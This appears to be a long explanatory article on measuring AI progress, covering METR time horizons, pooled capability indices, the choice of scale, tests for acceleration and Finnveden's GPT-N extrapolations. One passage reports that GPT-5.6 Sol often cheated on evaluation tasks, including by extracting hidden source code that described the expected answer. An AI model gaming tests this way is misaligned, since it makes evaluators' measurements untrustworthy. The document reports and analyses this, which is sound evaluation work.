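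These advantages take money and time. An analyst can link benchmarks using scores that other people have already published, but METR must pay people to do the tasks and then run every model on them itself. According to its tracker, evaluating a model involves about a thousand runs, plus checks for cheating and technical faults, and typically takes one to two weeks.

The method also depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult tasks are for models. In METR's suites, it is a fairly good guide overall. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates across models. But it can leave much of a single model's results at a given task length unexplained. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three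 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks METR included, rather than an even chance of success on each task.

### Whose time counts

The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. For example, the models failed in about 30 attempts to add comments to ten files, a job that took staff under five minutes but took a contractor 93. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a newcomer to the project, not for someone who already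 knows it.

People also fail, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human testers in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, even though they paid the testers for up to eight. They think this is artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Leaving out failed attempts can make a hard task look shorter than it is, if only the quickest people finish it.

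Random error may have the opposite effect on the longest tasks. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the highest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because of chance errors. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring its effect and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers its size very uncertain. It isn't clear whether this bias or the one from leaving out failures is larger.

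### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to see whether its software tasks were unusual. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and software tasks. On OSWorld and WebArena, where a model has to operate a computer or a website, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly than models in the other domains.

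Part of the gap in computer use may come from a narrow weakness. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. Epoch AI notes that people need a median of about 112 seconds for an OSWorld task, while the best systems at the time succeeded on only a little over 40% of them. That time includes seeing the screen and moving the mouse, which people do with almost no effort but models can fail at. Physical tasks are harder still, and METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

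In some domains, task length hardly predicts difficulty. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those between 30 and 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the model would still answer half the questions correctly for videos over 1,000 minutes long, but this does not mean it can do 16 hours of human work, because a person can skip through a long video and a question may depend on only a few moments. METR also found that o1's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, had no significant relationship with the price of the job, although expensive jobs presumably take longer.

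METR therefore excluded benchmarks from its main comparison if doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models. This rule is sensible, but it restricts the comparison to domains where the method works. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Even within software and research, benchmark tasks may be easier than the work they are meant to represent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models' horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

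### Two revisions in 2026

Changing the set of tasks can change existing horizons, which adding a new model cannot do. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised the wording or estimated length of 53 others. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

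GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on METR's old task suite to 214 on the new one, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The ratio between the two models' horizons therefore grew from 16 to 59, which makes the measured trend steeper. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and random variation, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its switch to different test software had a smaller effect.

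The larger suite narrowed the uncertainty about the best models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times, but the interval still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

The second revision, in March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR's program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The best models' horizons fell most because these models still succeeded on many of the longest tasks. Their curves therefore reached 50% near or beyond the longest task lengths in the data, where a shallower curve gives a longer horizon.

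Failures on very easy tasks can have the same effect. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success and it fails, the failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at 50% would. A few careless mistakes therefore make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

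METR then tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest, which gave every model the same slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. These differences are large but mostly stay within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

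### Running out of long tasks

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks on which it often fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR left out the small public part of the suite, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor.

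METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its report for February. In May it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", the limit of what the suite could reliably measure, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol added a further problem in June because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

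| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures keeps the tasks but assumes the model could not have solved them honestly, which nobody knows. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

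By September, METR (2026) was using five separate tasks to test capabilities in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One was a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible under a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which would be well beyond the old 16-hour limit. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,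 its staff judged none of the results useful. Adding longer tasks extends the scale but does not make human time a better guide to work that requires judgement.

### Converting pooled capability into hours

Ho and colleagues connected their capability scale to METR's. They took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, used a random 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the other 40%. The result was

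horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

with an *R*² of 0.85, which means that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Using one benchmark at a time instead of the pooled estimate gave a median *R*² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², so it predicted the horizons worse than their plain average would have, even though it is a software test.

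The table compares the formula with the horizons METR published before the March correction, all in minutes.

| Model | Capability | Formula | METR, original suite | METR, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

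For GPT-5, the formula gives 181 minutes, which is below METR's estimate of 214 on the enlarged suite. But Ho and colleagues fitted the formula before that suite existed, and its result is above METR's estimate on the original suite. Both differences are small compared with METR's interval, which runs from 117 to 480 minutes on the enlarged suite. The table isn't an independent test of the formula, because some of these models may have been used to fit it, and the thinking budgets may also differ.

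The two Claude models did considerably better on METR's tasks than the formula predicts. Ho and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which involves images. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. A single capability number averages such strengths and weaknesses, but METR's suite consists mostly of software and research tasks.

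The exponential also magnifies small errors in capability. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so an error of 0.1 changes it by about 45%. The old 16-hour limit of METR's task suite corresponds to a capability of 3.10 under the formula, only 0.45 units above GPT-5. Horizons from that suite therefore can't show whether the straight line continues for much stronger models.

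## What a point on a pooled scale means

Leading models' scores rise roughly linearly on Ho and colleagues' scale, while the time horizons of much the same models grow exponentially on METR's chart. The two trends are consistent, because each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40 in the conversion formula. But progress looks steady on the first chart and explosive on the second, and choosing between those descriptions requires knowing whether equal steps on a scale represent equal gains.

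On an interval scale, equal differences in score represent equal differences in what is being measured. Degrees Celsius qualify, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race form only an ordinal scale, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. Saying that AI progress is steady, or has doubled in speed, requires an interval scale.

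### The same scores on two scales

The four invented models had capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the two tests had difficulties of 0 and 3. Now replace each of these numbers by its exponential, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2.7, 2 becomes 7.4 and 3 becomes 20.1. The curve has to change to match:

expected score = capability / (capability + difficulty).

| Model | Old capability | New capability | Easy test, both scales | Hard test, both scales |
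|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 12% |
| C | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 27% |
| D | 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 50% |

The new formula predicts exactly the same scores as the old one, so no result on either test could favour one scale over the other. Yet the three equal steps are now 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7. If the models came out a year apart, steady progress now looks like acceleration. Replacing each capability *c* by −e^(−*c*) instead gives steps of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09, and progress seems to be slowing down.

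Shifting the zero of a pooled scale or changing its unit leaves the ratio between any two gaps in scores unchanged. Taking the exponential of every score keeps the models in the same order but does not preserve those ratios.

The old and new scales have equally simple properties, so simplicity is not a reason to treat the old one as the natural scale. Each step on the old scale adds the same amount to the logit on both tests, while doubling a model's capability on the new scale doubles its odds of a right answer on both.

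When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, they estimated the capability of an early version of GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. Capability on their scale is a WinoGrande logit, so it converts directly into right answers per wrong answer on that test, or the reverse.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Change, GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
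| Capability | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 2.7 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Wrong answers per right answer | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

The jump to GPT-5 is over one and a half times as large as the jump to GPT-4 on the capability scale and nearly four times as large in right answers per wrong answer, but it is smaller in wrong answers per right answer. Ho and colleagues note that many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4. They suggest that the many notable releases in between may have softened the effect, or that sparse early data made their estimates unreliable. Gregory Lewis's simpler explanation, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), is that the distances come from the statistical model's assumptions, so nobody should expect them to match how impressive a new model feels.

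### Where the spacing comes from

Ho and colleagues get definite distances because they assume a logistic curve. To check how much depends on that assumption, they replaced the curve with a clipped line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The two did about equally well in cross-validation, with an *R*² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. The logistic curve did better by 18 points on the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. A gap that large would normally be strong evidence for the logistic curve, but the comparison assumes that errors in the scores are independent, and errors for the same model or the same benchmark are probably correlated.

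Progress can look steady on one curve and slowing on the other. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. The logistic curve makes them equally spaced. On the clipped line the gains are 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress appears to be slowing.

In a large table the difference is smaller, because newer models have also been tested on harder benchmarks, where they score nearer the middle. Between 20% and 80%, the logistic curve stays within 2 percentage points of a straight line. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models. He found a correlation of 0.97 between models' values on the Epoch Capabilities Index and their ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index.

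But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. A large improvement raises the top rank by one if a developer releases it as a single model, but by 100 if the developer divides it into 100 small upgrades. Lewis worries that the index has a milder form of this problem, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If progress slowed and designers responded with tests that separate models over narrower ranges of ability, scores on the new tests would rise as fast as before, hiding the slowdown.

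The statistical model estimates a slope for each benchmark, so it can in principle distinguish this case from steady progress, but only under the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. On every benchmark, whether it tests school mathematics or computer use, a rise from 27% to 50% must then represent as much progress as a rise from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, Lewis argues, the scores determine only the order of the models.

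An analyst could try to avoid the problem by choosing benchmarks that all have the same slope. One more unit of capability would then add the same amount to the logit on every benchmark, which is a good reason to call the units equal. Lewis replies that they would be equal units of success at answering benchmark questions, rather than of capability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4, and converting the marks into logits doesn't change that.

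Lewis applies the same reasoning to time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If horizons measured capability in equal units, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He finds it more natural to think that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we mean by ability, though he regards this as partly a matter of taste.

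One reader replied to him that the index and the time horizon were the same thing in different units, since steady gains on a logit scale are exponential gains in odds. The mathematics is correct, and the four-model table illustrates it, but it doesn't settle which unit should be called "capability". Another reader pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, and that engineers manage by predicting a concrete outcome from whatever they can measure. On this view, general capability is too broad to measure, and the useful question is how likely a model is to complete a given kind of work.

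Lewis considers money perhaps the least bad measure of progress. In a further reply, the commenter agreed that revenue is a good number, but noted that if its trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. That extrapolation is absurd even though dollars have a true zero and equal units.

### A dispute from schools

Educational researchers have argued about this for decades because they want to know whether gaps between groups of children widen at school. Suppose one child's score rises from 20 to 80 while another's rises from 10 to 60. The gap grows from 10 points to 20 on the original scale but shrinks from 0.69 to 0.29 on a natural logarithmic scale, even though both scales put all four scores in the same order.

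Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang found such reversals in real data. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) examines American reading scores from the start of school to third grade. In one survey, plausible order-preserving rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in the early school years. In another, they greatly reduced that growth.

The closest counterpart to a pooled AI index is vertical scaling in educational testing, which links tests for successive school years onto one scale. Lewis notes that some methods make progress appear to speed up as children get older and others make it appear to slow down, and there is little evidence to show which is right. School testers may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of children, but the AI index had only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models when Lewis wrote, and many scores were missing.

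### Claims that survive rescaling

Many useful claims depend only on how the models rank and when they were released, so they remain true on any scale that preserves the ranking.

| True on every order-preserving scale | Depends on the spacing |
|---|---|
| o3 ranked above every earlier model | o3 was a bigger advance than o1 |
| One developer led throughout a given year | Its lead grew during the year |
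| A group of models reached a level 100 days after the leader | Progress was twice as fast as the year before |
| A model should score 60% on a given benchmark | A model is 60% of the way to a given level |

The lag between two groups of models is the most informative of these. In Epoch AI's data, the best open-weight (downloadable) model of 2025 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released on 25 July, with a value of 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, was the first model of any kind to reach that level, so Qwen3 was 100 days behind. Replacing every value with its exponential changes the distance between the two models but not the 100-day lag. The estimate is still uncertain because the two models' 90% intervals overlap, and adding or removing benchmarks could change their order.

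A claim that a model is ahead of a trend is less secure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examined how far Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had moved beyond its predecessor in two months. No earlier model had reached the same level, so the only way to estimate when the old trend would have reached it is to extend the trend line. That estimate depends on how the scale is spaced in a range that no other model has occupied.

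Expected benchmark scores do not depend on the spacing either, as the four-model table showed. Epoch AI suggests interpreting a value by the scores expected at that value on GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. This gives a point on the scale a concrete meaning, but the expected scores only roughly match those of individual models. Among models within one point of 130, GPT-4o scored 6% on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7% and GPT-4.1 nano 29%.

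### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Whether a trend accelerates seems to depend entirely on the scale. For example, one could define a model's capability as the date when the best model first reached its level. The models would stay in the same order, but the frontier would advance by exactly one year every year, with no acceleration.

A sudden change of speed is harder to remove by rescaling. A smooth rescaling can bend a straight line, but it cannot add or remove a sharp corner. It stretches the trend by the same factor just before and just after the corner, so the ratio of the new speed to the old stays the same there. If progress doubled in speed within a few weeks, the doubling would appear on any smoothly related scale.

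Ho and colleagues looked for such a corner by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of leading models. The best fit put the corner in April 2024. Capabilities rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as fast. Their rule for declaring an acceleration required a factor of 2, so the result fell just short. With data from before 2023, the factor was about 1.7.

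Epoch AI repeated the test on its index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024. The fitted line rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The bent line did better than a single straight one on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so the test cannot show that the change was sudden.

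Only 17 models set a record during the period, and just six came before the corner. Epoch AI's table shows how unevenly they are spread:

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 104.0 (Gopher) | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 14.6 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 7.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.5 |
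| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 26.7 |

The early values are too uncertain to establish how the pace of progress changed. Taken at face value, the values show progress slowing sharply for two years and then recovering, rather than a steady 8 points a year followed by a steady 15. But GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year of progress at the faster rate.

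Lewis thinks the corner may come from the benchmarks. Suppose models gain one unit a year in factual knowledge and two in reasoning, and that testers switch from knowledge tests to reasoning tests in 2024. The pooled score will start to rise twice as fast, although neither ability has sped up, because the scale itself has a corner where the tests change. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, just as developers were introducing models trained to reason at length. Lewis found that the new benchmarks' slopes were about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large values.

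He calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the statistical model correctly accounts for their steeper slopes. The older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most models in the data score near those benchmarks' ceilings.

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a factor of 1.75, while Epoch AI's own analysis of the horizons found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October of that year. Lewis argues that a similar artefact could affect METR's suite, which joins very short tasks to longer ones. Success on a longer task depends on many steps going right, so steady improvement could seem to speed up when models finish with the short tasks and start on the longer ones. If he is right, the two measures share a flaw, and their agreement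 is not independent confirmation.

### How often the test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, for which they knew the correct answer. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, doubled the rate of progress at the start of 2027, and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and looked for a change in the trend's slope. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if it affected all models. Detection took about four times as long when they increased the noise from half the realistic level to four times that level.

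Ho and colleagues also created data without any acceleration. The method still reported acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an analyst monitors 100 periods, progress doubles in speed in 20 of them, and the method catches all 20. At the average rate, it will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only two in five alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

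Even these error rates may be too low. In the simulations, benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate, whereas real benchmark designers react to the models they want to test. The simulations measure the effect of noise and missing scores, but not the effect of the changes in benchmarks that Lewis worries about.

### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic uses a similar test to look for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, includes the test among its autonomy evaluations. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits two straight lines, meeting at a chosen earlier model, to its own version of the index and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

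| Model at the corner | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three choices show faster progress, but the size of the increase depends heavily on where Anthropic puts the corner. With the corner at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so an error of 3 points in that model's score on the pooled scale would change the slope by about 18 points a year. Such an error is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, and a different reasonable selection could have emphasised other strengths.

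A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. It reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, not what the model could contribute to its successors. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The slope contributed to that judgement but could not decide it, because a breakthrough by people would bend the line in the same way as one by AI.

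Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model after Mythos Preview, did not continue the jump. According to the company's account, quoted in a comment under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic fitted a line to eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The commenter concluded that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research much.

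That inference is weak because Opus 4.7 came out later than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so its score doesn't measure the best that Anthropic could build. Opus 4.7 also doesn't affect the slope ratio, which counts only record-setting models. A developer therefore can't lower the ratio by releasing many models below its best, or raise it by keeping its best model private.

By the time of Claude Opus 5, the index had a more modest role. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the model's system card, that the index supported Anthropic's view that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos. Comparing two models' positions requires fewer assumptions about the scale than measuring the speed of progress. Mowshowitz also complains that the other tests of autonomy are saturated, leaving Anthropic to rely on impressions.

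### Placing people on the scale

Knowing which people would score 2.5 would make that value easier to interpret. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were AI models, using human scores from published studies.

| Group | Estimated capability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Models passed this level in late 2022 |
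| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 in this fit |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above every model in the data |

The steps from average humans to skilled generalists and from skilled generalists to domain experts are almost equal because of the scale used. Exponentiating the scale would make the second step nearly three times as large as the first. Rescaling doesn't change the dates on which models passed each group, but those dates still depend on whether the groups are in the right order.

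The lab got this order only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The studies had tested average people mostly on common sense, where they do well and AI models used to do poorly. For example, average people scored 84% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and 100% on a test of simple physics in pictures. Studies of generalists and experts had mostly used hard science questions. The statistical model estimates difficulty from AI results, so it rated common sense questions as hard, and doing well on them raised average people's ranking.

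When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average, so it concluded that missing data was probably the cause. That explains part of the problem, but the single scale also assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and AI models. A doctoral chemistry question is harder for people than a question about everyday objects, but the reverse may be true for an AI model.

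Each level is based on only a few scores, typically two to four per group. The top-performer level comes from two. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, the image-based geography test on which Ho and colleagues' predictions were poor. The other is the 90% that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored on the MATH problems. He took problems of every difficulty, but the lab entered his result under Level 5, which contains only the hardest. A forecast of when AI will reach "top performers" on this scale therefore depends on two people's results on two unrelated tests.

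A reader objected to the group names because average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs that AI has supposedly surpassed them at. The lab had already warned that its levels do not measure professional competence, because benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work that real jobs involve.

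## Extending a pooled trend to larger models

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden asked how much more compute a model built like GPT-3 would need to come close to the maximum score on the benchmarks OpenAI had used in 2020. He forecast average benchmark scores, so his results don't depend on whether equal steps on a capability scale are equal gains. He published the forecast before much larger models existed and later added their results to the same graphs, so readers can compare his forecast with the actual scores.

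### Scores against loss

OpenAI had plotted the scores of GPT-3 and the seven smaller models against model size. Finnveden thought this was the wrong axis for a forecast. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was wasteful for the small ones and barely enough for GPT-3. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size. A line through these results starts too high and rises too slowly, so it underestimates what larger models could do with the right amount of text.

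Finnveden instead plotted rescaled scores in 11 categories against the logarithm of each model's loss, which reflects both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The method assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally good at the benchmarks, even if one is smaller and was trained on more text. He called this the crucial assumption and was happy to make it.

Later work supports him for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of research on small models, cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across such models, even when they differ in scale, architecture and the way text is cut into tokens. The eight GPT-3 models meet this condition. There is less reason to put models from different companies on one axis, because their training data differ.

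He used the logarithm of the loss because of how loss depends on compute. If loss follows *L* = *A* · *C*^(−*a*), then

ln *L* = ln *A* − *a* · ln *C*,

so a straight line against the logarithm of loss is also a straight line against the logarithm of compute. This breaks down when loss gets close to its floor, which the simple formula leaves out. Finnveden expected that benchmark scores would then keep improving with compute much as before.

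In most categories the eight points lay roughly on a straight line. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, which tests whether one statement is consistent with another, using questions people wrote to fool earlier models. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and logistic curves to the data, but he did not use straight lines to extend the three exceptions. He also left ANLI out of the logistic forecasts because GPT-3 had only just begun to improve on it.

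The choice of curve strongly affects the extrapolation. Suppose a pooled score is 50% at some level of compute and 80% at a hundred times as much. The table shows how many more orders of magnitude of compute are needed to reach higher scores on each curve. The third curve is a power law, on which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

| Curve through both points | From 80% to 95% | From 80% to 99% |
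|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Logistic | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Power law | 3.0 | 6.5 |

All three curves fit the two known scores perfectly, but their estimates of the compute needed for 95% differ by a factor of a hundred. Finnveden thought straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%. He preferred the logistic curve as a central guess, though he suspected it was somewhat pessimistic because the points showed little sign of bending yet.

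### From loss to compute

To turn loss into compute, Finnveden used a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. It gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens until it stops improving:

*L* = [(*N*₀ / *N*)^(*α* / *β*) + *D*₀ / *D*]^*β*,

where *N*₀, *D*₀, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. Either too few parameters or too few tokens will keep the loss high. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations if the model sees each token once. For any target loss, Finnveden could therefore look for the combination of *N* and *D* with the smallest product.

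With Kaplan and colleagues' constants, the most compute-efficient approach is to increase the data in proportion to *N*^0.74, so compute grows in proportion to *N*^1.74. Ten thousand times as much compute is then enough to train a model about 200 times as large on about 50 times as much text.

The same OpenAI paper had a simpler law that linked loss directly to compute. The two laws contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, because beyond that point the simpler law predicts a lower loss than 6 × *N* × *D* operations could achieve. The leading explanation was that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer passes through the data, a saving that has to end once they need only one pass. Finnveden therefore relied on the law with both size and data. Another set of constants from the same paper would have raised his compute estimates two- to fivefold. GPT-3 used about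 six times the compute that his formula gave for its loss.

He concluded that GPT-3 fit the trend from the smaller models. Near-optimal scores seemed to require at least about 1,000 times more compute, which would have cost around $1 billion at the prices of the time. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought a further hundredfold increase on top of that might be. He thought models would more likely than not get there with 100,000 to 1 million times more compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Taking into account better methods, cheaper hardware and possible shortages of data, he expected it to actually cost $1 billion to $10 billion and happen within five to ten years.

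Three and six orders of magnitude differ by a factor of a thousand, so the forecast was wide. It also depended on developers finding enough text. The largest public collection held a little over a trillion tokens, and Finnveden thought other sources could provide at least ten times as much.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Google did not report PaLM's loss, so in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden estimated it from these two numbers. He then compared PaLM's scores with the logistic curves he had fitted to the GPT-3 results alone.

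PaLM's average score was right on the trend. The model scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, on it for common sense and reading, and below it on general-knowledge questions, filling in missing words or endings, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden attached little importance to the average because it depended on arbitrary category weights. He also thought that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 models, so a result on the trend was, if anything, slightly low. A reader added that PaLM's result was unsurprising because Google had followed much the same scaling strategy as OpenAI.

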